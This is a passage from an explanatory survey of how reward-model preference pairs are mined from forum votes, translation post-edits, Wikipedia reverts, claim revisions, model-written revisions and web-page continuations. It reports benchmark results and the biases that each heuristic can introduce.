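To choose a source of votes, *WorldPM* trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. It also tried training on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone, and compared the results with ArmoRM, an existing open reward model. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly; guessing would score 50%. The first test uses choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. The second pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, and the third, RMB, relies mainly on GPT-4's judgments.

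| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Quora | Reddit | ArmoRM (for comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena choices | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Correct answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange did better than the other two forums on every test. A model trained on Reddit's pairs predicted Arena visitors' choices only slightly better than guessing. The same rule produced quite different models depending on whose votes it used. The topic mattered much less, since votes on mathematics answers alone did about as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange, even on general conversation.

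The researchers then built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. They followed the loss on three kinds of test as training progressed:

- Adversarial tests contain answers with planted factual errors, or well-written answers that are incomplete or off-topic. The loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
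- Objective tests cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests, and the smallest model on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones.
- Subjective tests use the preferences of Arena visitors, expert annotators and GPT-4. More data did not help models of any size, and the loss sometimes rose.

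The researchers suspect that style explains part of the last result. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% where it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level while accuracy on the second rose. The votes favoured longer answers, but at first the model favoured them even more strongly. With more data it relied less on length, while some of the subjective tests still favoured longer answers. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 256 answers, it also picked shorter ones as training went on.

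Adjusting for length and formatting made the largest model look better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that forum voters and the test judges still prefer different things. Late in training, the loss also rose on questions that merely sound dangerous. The researchers interpret this as growing caution, although they were training on votes on programming and mathematics answers and had not set out to teach caution.

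### Do votes track quality?

The adversarial results are good evidence that votes carry information about quality. If voters had rewarded only confidence and charm, more votes should not have made a model better at rejecting fluent answers with planted errors.

Votes also influence later votes. In a randomised experiment on a social news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave some new comments an artificial first upvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments than untreated ones, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected them. With a 25% increase, a comment that would have scored 80 points scores 100 and overtakes a rival with 90, so a rule that compares net votes would reverse the pair.

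First votes on a real forum aren't random, so the effect of herding may not average out over millions of pairs as random noise would. A reader can finish a one-line joke and vote for it while someone else is halfway through a long explanation. If short comments tend to get the first votes, herding increases their lead, and the reward model learns to favour them. This would be a bias in the sense of the fourth premise, and the experiment shows how it could grow, but not how large it is in any of these datasets.

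Length also seems to matter in the Stanford pairs. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that the difference in length between two comments predicts some, but not all, of the marks. Pairs whose comments are equally long still contain information about which one won.

Correctness appears to matter less to people asking questions than one might expect. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict which answers askers accepted on Stack Exchange's mathematics site. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random accepted answer above a random unaccepted one, so guessing scores 0.5. Programs that checked correctness scored at most 0.55, while written criteria such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" scored about 0.65. The programs may simply be poor at checking informal proofs. The study also looked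 at acceptance rather than votes, though both vote formulas for Stack Exchange give acceptance some weight.

### Whose votes they are

Upvotes come from people who had an account, read the thread and chose to vote, but the total does not identify them. Stack Exchange has traditionally also required users to earn some reputation on the site before voting, so its voters tend to be people whose own posts others had approved. This may be one reason its pairs did better than Reddit's.

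Moderation may be another. *WorldPM* tried removing pairs where an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. This improved results on every benchmark for the Quora pairs but made little difference for the Stack Exchange pairs, which the paper attributes to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. This filtering replaces some of the voters' judgments with those of the older reward model, whose preferences came from a different source.

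Large communities can also outvote small ones. To prevent this, Movva and colleagues used at most 1,000 pairs from each subreddit. Researchers who use the Stanford dataset commonly take at most five pairs from each post, so that one popular thread doesn't supply hundreds. Both limits are decisions about how much each group of voters should count, although they look like routine data cleaning.

Communities sometimes prefer opposite things. Movva and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of texts from each of several datasets and had a language model mark which text in each pair showed a given property more. They then compared how the property affected a text's chance of winning, with length held constant. A flippant joke in place of advice made a text more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. Reddit voters also favoured a critical stance that emphasised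 negative consequences, while annotators of the Community Alignment dataset disliked it.

A forum's norms also affect what people write there. Dolan (2026), in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*, reports on a study in which users who received downvotes posted more and softened their tone. If writers adapt like this, both comments in a pair may already suit the voters' taste, and the pairs will contain fewer examples of what the community discourages.

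### What Reddit voters reward

Most people who vote on a forum thread did not ask the question. The person who asked needs an answer that works, while the thousands who read the thread later may want something interesting, funny or reassuring.

Movva and colleagues measured some of these preferences in an updated version of the Stanford pairs. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, automatically identified recurring differences between the paired comments, and tested which ones predicted the winner after adjusting for length. The table shows how much a comment's predicted chance of winning changes when it has the property and its rival doesn't, compared with the reverse. An increase of ten percentage points means the comment with the property wins about 55% of otherwise even comparisons.

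| Property of the comment | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 |
| Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 |
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 |
| A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Informal language or slang | +7 |
| No measurements, exact data or external links | +7 |
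| A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 |
| A brief reply without substance | −12 |

Most developers would welcome the largest effect, which is for direct advice. On the reward scale used earlier, its 31-point change corresponds to about 0.64 points, compared with 0.16 for an unqualified answer and 0.06 for a joke. A reward model trained on these pairs should therefore learn mainly to answer the question. It would also learn some preference for sounding certain and for leaving out exact data and links, though nobody chose either as a goal. Rewarding unqualified answers conflicts with the 2021 study's criterion that an honest model's confidence should match its accuracy.

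Only 12 of the 25 Reddit properties passed the significance test. The small effect for jokes probably did not, although the separate comparison across datasets also found that jokes help on Reddit. The descriptions of the properties are approximate, because a language model wrote them after reading a few examples of each difference. This may be why anecdotes instead of actionable guidance gained ten points, yet general advice instead of personal anecdotes gained seven. The analysis can't establish that slang or certainty caused anyone to vote, though a reward model would learn the preference either way.

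### How much of popularity fits into words

A developer might hope to list everything that voters reward, remove the unwanted items and keep the rest. Spangher and colleagues tested how far such a list can go. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had received them, including votes on jokes and stories, decisions by editors and reviewers, and prizes. For each task, they trained one model on scores for explicit criteria, some checked by a program and others by a language model following a written description. A second model could also read the text itself. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

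$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit for short stories, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792, so the share is $0.165/0.292 \approx 57\%$. For r/Jokes, the share was about 85%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest things to describe. Two of the strongest criteria for jokes were shareability and whether the joke misdirected the reader before a reveal.

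Part of the full model's advantage on stories came from features the researchers considered irrelevant to quality. Correcting for up to 70 of these lowered its AUC by 0.05, about a sixth of its lead over random guessing. Adding more criteria, improving their wording and using stronger judges did not close the remaining gap.

Community votes were harder to put into words than the choices of editors and prize juries, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares but that change too often for anyone to write down. They do not claim that the gap is such knowledge.

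To see whether drifting taste could explain the gap, they trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, and the gap remained. The test doesn't measure how quickly taste changes. A reward model trained on old votes would still favour what the forum liked at the time, including jokes its members have since tired of.

The preferences that are hard to describe may still be desirable. When the two models ranked 7,236 machine-written stories, the one limited to explicit criteria ranked stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model ranked them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. On real stories, the full model's top choice matched the voters' more often. A developer who used only the written criteria could inspect them but would lose some of what readers value. Training on the votes keeps more of what readers value, but it also keeps preferences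 that are hard to approve or reject because nobody has managed to describe them.

### A careful late answer and a witty early one

In an invented example, a tenant asks a legal-advice forum whether a landlord can keep the deposit because of a scuffed wall. Five minutes later, someone jokes, "Only if the wall was paying rent too," and gets 840 net votes. Six hours later, someone else explains the difference between damage and ordinary wear, warns that the law depends on where the tenant lives, and lists which photographs and documents to gather. This answer gets 210 net votes.

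The net-vote rule makes the joke the chosen text. If the tenant accepted the careful answer, the *WorldPM* formula would raise that answer's total to 211, but the joke would still be chosen. A minimum margin wouldn't exclude the pair either, because the joke has four times as many votes and so looks like an especially clear winner. The Stanford rule produces no pair, because the comment with more votes was posted earlier.

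Leaving the pair out is reasonable if the joke won because more people saw it. Suppose 20,000 people read the joke but only 4,000 were still around to read the careful answer. If the joke's net upvotes equal 4.2% of its readers and the careful answer's equal 5.25%, the careful answer did better among those who read it, but vote totals don't include the number of readers.

Now suppose the careful answer came first and the joke six hours later, with the same vote totals as before. The Stanford rule keeps this pair and marks the joke as better. The joke had less time to collect votes, so its lead is stronger evidence that the forum's readers preferred it. But correcting for time doesn't make readers' enjoyment a better guide to what the tenant needed, which was to know what to do about the deposit.

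One such pair would do little harm, because a reward model learns from the average of many threads, and in the Reddit analysis direct advice had a much larger effect than jokes. Such pairs become a problem if similar threads are common on the subjects people will use the model for.

### The case for votes

Votes give each text a large number of judges, which paid comparisons rarely do. The r/Jokes data that Spangher and colleagues collected contain at least 76 million votes on 384,000 jokes, or about 200 per joke. With so many votes, one person's bad mood or unusual taste has little effect on the total. People also vote during their ordinary reading, without a researcher's instructions influencing what they value.

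*WorldPM* takes this argument further. It argues that people don't fully understand their own preferences, and that a model should learn from natural choices rather than the conscious labels of a few annotators. On this view, the lack of written instructions is an advantage, because instructions would limit the model to what their writers had thought of. But forum users are a particular group with their own habits, and having more of them vote doesn't make them representative of the people who will use an AI model.

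The practical evidence is stronger. The researchers further trained the 72-billion-parameter model, already trained on votes, on about 7,000 expert comparisons. Its accuracy at judging code was 69.3%, compared with 60.8% for a model trained on the expert comparisons alone, and its agreement with Arena visitors rose from 64.8% to 66.7%. The benefit was much smaller with 800,000 purpose-made comparisons, and accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 86.2%. Votes are therefore most useful to developers with few other comparisons.

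When the team trained a language model by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had first been trained on votes raised the language model's score on the team's own coding test from 56.6 to 64.5 and on creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1. The writing gain suggests that votes can help with matters of taste, even though the reward model's loss on subjective tests had not improved with more votes.

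The researchers note that developers can now check many mathematics and programming answers with programs, which reduces the need for a reward model in the areas where more votes helped most consistently. Developers still need one for subjective questions, where the researchers expect better annotation and better models of preference to help more than additional votes.

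## Edits and drafts: treating the later version as better

An edit takes more effort than an upvote, because the editor has to read a passage, find something wrong with it and write a replacement. The two versions also cover the same subject in mostly the same words, so they differ in fewer ways than two forum comments do. The heuristic marks the later version as better, so a paid rater could apply it by checking the dates.

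Which version comes last depends on who can overwrite the others. Translators who correct machine output have to follow their clients' house style. Wikipedia editors who patrol recent changes can restore the old text within seconds, which favours whatever was there before. Authors revising a paper after peer review have to satisfy the reviewers, which they can do by claiming less. Treating the later version as better therefore rewards house style, existing text and weaker claims along with any improvement in the text.

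### Correcting a machine's translation

Companies that publish machine translations often pay a translator to correct them first, a job known as post-editing, and typically discard the machine's version. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping both versions as a preference pair. A rater who compares two plausible translations has to weigh fluency against faithfulness, formality and terminology, and earlier research had found such comparisons less reliable than ratings on a five-point scale. A post-editor starts from the machine's version and tries to improve it, so the preference exists before the second text does. This is a good reason to think the editor replaced the text because it seemed deficient, but it doesn't establish what the client was paying the editor to regard as better.

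Berger and colleagues tested the idea on 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian ones from Microsoft's software. They measured how often their model, Tower-Base, gave the post-edit a higher average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) than the uncorrected translation. Before training, it did so in 57.8% of the German test pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the post-edits raised this to 61.7%, but it also made the uncorrected translations more probable, because the two versions are so similar. A variant of direct preference optimisation that trains the model to keep a fixed gap between the two versions raised the figure to 68.3%, and combining the two methods raised it to 69.9%. On an automatic measure of translation quality, the best trained model scored 95.9, compared with 95.6 for the human post-edits.

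The editors left 57% of the Russian translations unchanged. A text can't form a preference pair with itself, so preference training omits these translations, even though leaving a text unchanged is the clearest sign of an editor's approval. *CAPO* (2025), a training method for multilingual models, later used post-edits as ready-made pairs on the grounds that they reflect human judgments of correctness and fluency.

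Edits also reflect company vocabulary. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) collected 123,518 in-house corrections in which an editor replaced the machine's German term with another, both from the company's dictionary. That dictionary lists 27 translations of "transfer". Some of the corrections fix real mistakes, since transferring a phone call is not the same as handing over goods. Others follow a corporate style guide, and editors also differ in the terms they choose.

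After fine-tuning on the corrections, the model used a valid term 94.4% of the time but the editor's term only 53.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 86.9% and 43.5%. Giving it the dictionary raised the first figure to 98.2% but lowered the second to 37.1%, so having the list of permitted terms did not help it choose the preferred one. Further training, including preference training on the pairs, raised the fine-tuned model's use of the editor's term to 56.3% without significantly changing its score on a general measure of translation quality. This is progress for the company, but a developer who used the same pairs to train a general assistant would be teaching it one firm's vocabulary, and an ordinary quality score might not reveal that.

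Corrections also go out of date. *StalePO* (2026) points out that companies can't afford new post-edits every time they replace the underlying model, so most available pairs correct an older system's output. Editors patch a translation rather than start again, which leaves much of the old system's wording in place. The paper argues that old post-edits are typically worse than a current model's own translations in most respects and better in only a few. In such cases, a current model trained to imitate the correction would get worse, even though the correction improved on the original text.

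When users correct an AI model's answers, their edits follow their own style. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to train models on logs of these edits. A developer can treat the edited answer as the chosen text, train the model to imitate it directly, or penalise the model according to how much the user had to change. Combining these signals worked better across a range of settings than using only one. None of them distinguishes a correction that any user would want from one that suits only the person who made it.

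### Professional writers editing a model's prose

Editing fiction relies more on taste than correcting a translation does, because a translator can check a correction against the source text. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited, with about eight edits per paragraph. The edited version of each paragraph is the chosen text, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. The best reward model learned from both the pairs and the scores.

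The researchers tested it on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five sources. For comparison, they also tested Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text but does not measure quality. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each ranked correctly.

| Test | Judges | Reward model trained on edits | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written against machine-written text | Experts | 99.8 | 100.0 |
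| Long stories by people and models | Experts | 80.6 | 72.6 |
| Held-out paragraphs from the edited collection | Experts | 72.6 | 56.5 |
| Award-winning authors against student imitations | Experts | 67.3 | 47.3 |
| Answers on Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 51.0 | 48.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 |

The AI-text detector Pangram had a higher average than any language model not trained on the edits, so this benchmark partly rewards recognising machine writing. The reward model learned more than that, because it also did better than chance when people had written both texts. It did no better than chance at predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena's visitors. No model in the study reached 60% on those choices, which suggests that they are noisy, but the visitors may also want something different from what the editors wanted.

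The editors had trained in creative writing, many in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, and the nine writers who checked the reward model also came from MFA programmes. For each of 100 machine-written drafts, the nine writers ranked the original, a randomly chosen machine edit, and whichever of 20 machine edits the reward model scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, where 1 is best. This is good evidence that the reward model picks edits that MFA-trained writers like, but it doesn't show whether other readers like them.

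The same three researchers had analysed the edits in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). Writers made 10.2 edits on average to texts they had rated 2 out of 10, and 2.4 to those they had rated 10. They corrected fewer clichés and awkward phrases in the better texts, but cut unnecessary exposition about as often from those as from the worse ones. Cutting exposition therefore looks more like following a convention of literary prose than repairing a fault. A reward model trained on the edits could penalise exposition in instructions for taking a medicine, where the reader may need it.

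These pairs will also become dated, because they correct writing by models from 2024. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes expert-level writing by models fine-tuned on books.

### Reverts restore the older text

On Wikipedia, an editor reverts a contribution by restoring the article to its earlier state. If a dataset treats the latest version as better, the chosen text after a revert is the older wording. Suppose a newcomer updates a town's population without citing a source, and a patroller undoes the change. The patroller has followed a sensible rule about sources, but the chosen text in the resulting pair has the outdated number.

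The vandalism pairs from the 2021 pre-training study avoided some of this by using only reverts whose comments mentioned suspected vandalism. A broader approach is to measure how much of each edit survives. Sarkar, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *StRE*, who built a model to predict the quality of Wikipedia edits, measured how far each edit had moved the article towards a later version of it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}}{S}$$

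Here $D_{\text{before}}$ is the distance from the article before the edit to the later version, $D_{\text{after}}$ is the distance from the article just after the edit to that same version, and $S$ is the size of the edit. All three count the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. An edit that survives intact scores 1, and one that somebody reverts scores −1. Sarkar and colleagues averaged the score over up to ten later revisions and labelled the edit damaging if the average was below zero. They preferred this to counting reverts because editors in a dispute also revert good edits.

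The measure still favours the existing text. If a newcomer adds a useful explanation of 100 characters and the next editor condenses it, keeping 40 of those characters, the score is $(40 - 60)/100 = -0.2$. The addition counts as damaging even though it led to a better article. In the dataset, 28% of the 21.8 million edits received this label.

Some reverts involve no disagreement. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined 12,666 article edits by newcomers that were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers reverted 1,375 of these themselves, typically after a minute, mostly to correct small slips or remove test edits. Other editors took a median of 105 minutes to revert the rest.

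Editors more often revert edits by newcomers and people without accounts. In the data for *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), which cover 47 languages, the revert rate was 28% for anonymous users and 8% for all users. Part of the gap exists because these groups make more mistakes, as *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) acknowledges. But editors can also see whether a contributor has an account, and *Taboo and Collaborative Knowledge Production* (2023) cites earlier findings that they are stricter in moderating contributors who have no account or have made few edits.

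A reward model could learn to mark down the way newcomers write, for example a conversational tone or a reference in the wrong format, even though it never receives contributors' names. If patrollers forgive such features in a familiar colleague's edits but revert them in a stranger's, the pairs will make these features seem more important than they are.

Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, describe how a Wikimedia Foundation team handled this kind of data when developing ORES, a service that scores edits and articles for Wikipedia's volunteers. The team used existing records where it could establish how people had made them. On the Portuguese Wikipedia, for instance, it found that editors had applied a quality scale to articles consistently. Halfaker and Geiger also warn that relying on past decisions without understanding the conditions behind them can cause problems.

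Where no suitable record existed, volunteers labelled samples by hand. The labelling page hid who had made each edit, to reduce bias against certain kinds of editors. For damaging edits, the volunteers also recorded whether the contributor seemed to be acting in good faith. Patrollers wanted this distinction, which a revert doesn't show, because they respond differently to a vandal and to a beginner who has broken a rule by accident.

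Labellers did not see editors' names, but the trained model's scores still depended on whether an editor was registered. In one demonstration, ORES gave an edit a 6.1% chance of being damaging if a registered user had made it and an 8.8% chance if an unregistered user had made the identical edit. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) compared ORES scores with the researchers' own coding of edits. Agreement was closest for unregistered editors (AUC 0.81) and weaker for first-time editors with accounts (0.70) and other registered editors (0.66). Hand labels removed one source of bias from the data, but the developers still had to test the model on each group separately.

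Reverts can also change who writes the next version. Halfaker and Geiger summarise research that links fast, impersonal quality control to a long decline in the number of Wikipedia editors. If editors whose work is reverted tend to leave, those who remain increasingly share the taste that the reverts enforced.

### Revised claims and papers

Kialo is a debating site where users post short claims and suggest changes to them, which moderators accept or reject. In *Learning From Revisions*, Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021) collected 124,312 claims with their histories. Pairing each version with the next gave 210,222 pairs. The researchers assumed that every version was better than all the earlier ones, so they also paired versions further apart, such as the first and the fourth, for a total of 377,659.

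They then tested the assumption, which few builders of mined datasets do. Two of them examined 315 revisions and judged that 93% improved the claim, 3% made no difference and 2% made it worse. They disagreed about the rest. This strongly supports treating later versions as better on Kialo, although the judges knew which version was the revision, and moderators had already rejected suggestions they disliked. The result may not hold on a site where anyone can overwrite anything.

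"Improved" mostly meant better phrased. Moderators had labelled 30% of the revisions as clarifications, 28% as corrections of typing or grammar and 9% as added or corrected links, while 27% had no label. Skitalinskaya and colleagues conclude that the revisions mainly concern how a claim should be phrased. When a revision only corrects the spelling of a false claim, the false claim still becomes the chosen text.

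The labels can hide more contentious choices. One revision changed "African American soldiers" to "Black soldiers", and Kialo's records list it as a correction of typing or grammar. People disagree about which term to use, for reasons unrelated to grammar. Enough revisions of this kind would teach a reward model to prefer one term, and a developer who looked only at the labels would not notice.

A model can learn to recognise the visible part of an improvement, such as an added link, without knowing whether the linked page supports the claim. The best classifier in the study identified the later version in 89% of the revisions that concerned links, compared with 70% of the clarifications. Reddit voters, as described earlier, slightly favoured comments without exact data or links, so a developer who combined the two sources would be averaging opposite preferences that nobody had chosen.

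People edit text for many reasons besides improving it. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys research on why people edit. A common scheme separates surface edits, such as formatting and spelling, from edits that change the meaning by adding information, checking facts or simplifying. Other schemes include vandalism, and some have special categories for newspaper headlines. The survey gives no overall figure for how many edits aim at quality, and any such figure would depend on the source. It reports that simplifying edits on Wikipedia, like vandalism, tend to be reverted more often, so pairs made from reverts may favour the more complicated version.

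In *Re3*, Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2024) labelled 11,648 sentence edits in 314 scientific papers that their authors had revised after peer review. On average, there were 18.5 edits for every 100 sentences in the original, of which 11.2 changed facts, evidence or claims. Roughly four edits in ten therefore changed something else, mainly grammar and clarity. Authors often added sentences and seldom deleted any, so the later draft is usually longer.

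Authors control the wording of their papers, but reviewers influence whether a journal or conference accepts the work. In 42 of the papers, annotators found 560 sentences in which reviewers asked for something that might lead to a change, and they traced 413 links from these requests to edits. Some requests surely improved the papers. But an author who disagrees with a reviewer may still add the suggested reference or weaken a conclusion, because arguing could be harder than giving in. The later draft is then the one the reviewers would accept, even if the author may not think it is better.

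### One edit, two changes

Many edits improve a text in one respect and change it in another. In an invented example, a draft reads "Aspirin went on sale in 1889 and prevents heart attacks." After review, the author changes it to "Aspirin went on sale in 1899 and may prevent heart attacks in some people." The new date is correct and the claim is softer, and the heuristic marks the whole second sentence as better.

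Suppose a reward model gives $a$ points for the correct date and $b$ points for the softer claim. The revised sentence then scores $a + b$ points higher than the original, and the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on that difference. If $a + b = 2$, the loss is 0.13 whether the date earned both points, the softening earned both, or the date earned three and the softening lost one, so the pair provides no evidence about which of these is correct.

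Training will still settle on one of them, and it tends to favour whichever the model detects most easily. The word "may" is easier to detect than a correct year, which takes knowledge to recognise. Suppose the model's internal signal for softening has a strength of 1 and its signal for the correct date has a strength of 0.2. The smallest weights that produce a two-point lead then give about 1.92 points to softening and 0.08 to the date. The model would give a softened sentence with the wrong date an 86% chance of beating a confident sentence with the right date.

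More data helps if the two changes sometimes occur separately. Pairs that correct only a date would teach the model to reward correct dates. Pairs that change only the strength of a claim would set the reward for softening, based on how often authors soften claims compared with how often they strengthen them. If they soften three times as often, the earlier calculation for yes-or-no properties gives softening a reward of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ points. That may be right for the aspirin sentence, where the softer claim is also more accurate, but a model with a general preference for softer claims would also favour "the Earth may orbit the Sun". Neither this preference nor Reddit voters' preference for unqualified answers is a preference for confidence that matches accuracy.

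A developer could split the aspirin edit into two pairs, one for the date and one for the softened claim. The date pair is easy to mark, but someone has to decide whether the softer claim is better, and the heuristic was supposed to make that kind of decision unnecessary.

### Revisions written by a model

A developer can have one model revise another's answers, changing as little as possible, instead of waiting for people to edit texts. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* with a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). They had GPT-4-turbo revise answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the weaker model they wanted to improve, then treated each original as the rejected text and its revision as the chosen one. They prompted GPT-4-turbo to make the answers clearer, more correct and more engaging, so readers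 can inspect part of the criterion, but nobody checked whether a given revision was better than the original.

Small changes should leave fewer irrelevant differences for a model to learn, as with the altered captions described earlier. To test this, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. In two of them, a judge picked the better of two answers, which came from Llama in one dataset and from other models in the other. In the third, "Stronger Preferred", the chosen text was a new answer by GPT-4-turbo and the rejected text was Llama's answer. The chosen answers come from the same strong model as CLAIR's, but the two answers in each pair differ in many more ways.

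The table gives the overlap in wording between the paired texts and the change in Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45%, and each change is based on the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training.

| Dataset | Overlap in wording | Gain with the best training method | Gain with direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
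| CLAIR | 43% | +7.65 | +0.55 |
| Judge, Llama's answers | 39% | +4.65 | +4.00 |
| Judge, other models' answers | 18% | +2.70 | +1.10 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | +2.45 | −5.00 |

The most informative result is for Stronger Preferred, where the only gain came from fine-tuning on the chosen answers and ignoring the rejected ones. Every method that used both answers in each pair made the model worse, even though the chosen answers, from GPT-4-turbo, were generally better than the rejected ones, from Llama. The likely reason is that the model being trained also learned irrelevant differences between the two models' answers.

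CLAIR's lead is less secure. On a later version of the benchmark, CLAIR still came first, but the best gains from the four datasets all fell between 4.80 and 5.95 points. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, CLAIR gave a gain of 5.08 points, while the pairs that a judge had picked from Llama's own answers gave 7.63, the largest gain among the preference-training methods.

CLAIR's success also depended on how the researchers trained on it. Direct preference optimisation only widens the gap between the two texts, which it can do even while making both less probable. The best method, APO-zero, pushes the chosen text up and the rejected text down separately:

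$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ measure how far training has raised the probability of the chosen and rejected answers, on the same scale as in direct preference optimisation. This objective suits CLAIR because GPT-4-turbo's revisions are usually better than Llama's own answers. If the chosen texts are worse than the model's own, as with outdated post-edits, a variant that lowers the probability of both works better. A pair records only which text is better, not whether either is good enough to imitate.

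Even a small revision can change several things. In an example from the paper, a user asks about a table of five restaurants, and Llama's answer says at one point that two are in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected this to three and also added an unrequested remark about the city's fame as a culinary capital. Models trained on CLAIR pairs wrote longer answers, by about 520 characters with APO-zero and 970 with direct preference optimisation.

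*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) revised answers one highlighted passage at a time and kept every intermediate version. This turned 277 answers into 1,303 pairs that each contain a single targeted revision. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary comparisons of two answers. Pairing each original with its final version worked better still, though this gave only 277 pairs and each one combined all the revisions to an answer. The most useful pairs for training are therefore not always the easiest to interpret, but a developer who keeps the intermediate versions can still look up what each revision changed.

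## Order: treating what comes next as better

An editor at least intends to improve a text. Heuristics based on order don't depend on any such intention, so they can be applied to any sequence. Some researchers train reward models to prefer the passage that actually follows another on a web page. The instruction to a paid rater would be exactly "Prefer whatever came next." Others grade an AI model's answer by what the user writes after receiving it. For that method, the instruction would be "Prefer the answer after which the user sounded happier."

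### The real continuation of a web page

Fan and colleagues trained reward models on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text. They joined the pages into one long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens, which makes about 7,200 chunks. The first 512 tokens of a chunk served as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the chosen text. The rejected texts were the continuations of the other chunks in the same training batch, so in a batch of 32, each prompt had one chosen continuation and 31 rejected ones. For a batch of $B$ chunks, the loss is

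$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\log\left(1+e^{\,s(x_i,\,y_j)-s(x_i,\,y_i)}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ its real continuation and $y_j$ the continuation of another prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over all the mismatches. The researchers added a small penalty on large scores, because noisy pairs can otherwise lead a reward model to exaggerate the differences between texts.

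A reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. It gained up to 16.1 points on the benchmark's mathematics questions and up to 5.4 on its safety questions. With batches of eight, which gave each prompt only seven rejected continuations, the overall gain was 1.0 point. A second collection of mathematical pages, which earlier research had found less useful for training language models, gave an overall gain of 5.3 points.

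The gain depended heavily on where the researchers cut the text. Overall, it was 7.7 points when cuts could fall mid-sentence and 0.8 when they fell only between sentences. In mathematics, it dropped from 16.1 to 4.6. Fan and colleagues think cutting anywhere produced harder comparisons. Their method of keeping sentences whole discarded many passages and left batches of unrelated pages, where the topic alone is enough to identify the right continuation. Cutting anywhere left neighbouring passages from the same page in a batch, so the reward model had to distinguish the one that followed from the prompt.

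Cutting mid-sentence also adds a grammatical clue. If a prompt ends with "the area of the", the continuation can start with "triangle is" but not with "because we". This clue would help little on a benchmark whose answers begin with a new sentence, so it probably doesn't account for the gain. But the two methods differed in both the cuts and the mix of passages, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

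### How much the pairs added

The gains are measured at the highest score that a reward model reached at any point in training, and scores on different kinds of questions peaked at different times. Without the penalty on large scores, the peaks were higher for mathematics, safety and the remaining questions, but the overall average peaked lower, at 6.4 points. A developer has to choose one version of the model without using the benchmark to find the best moment, so they should expect a smaller gain.

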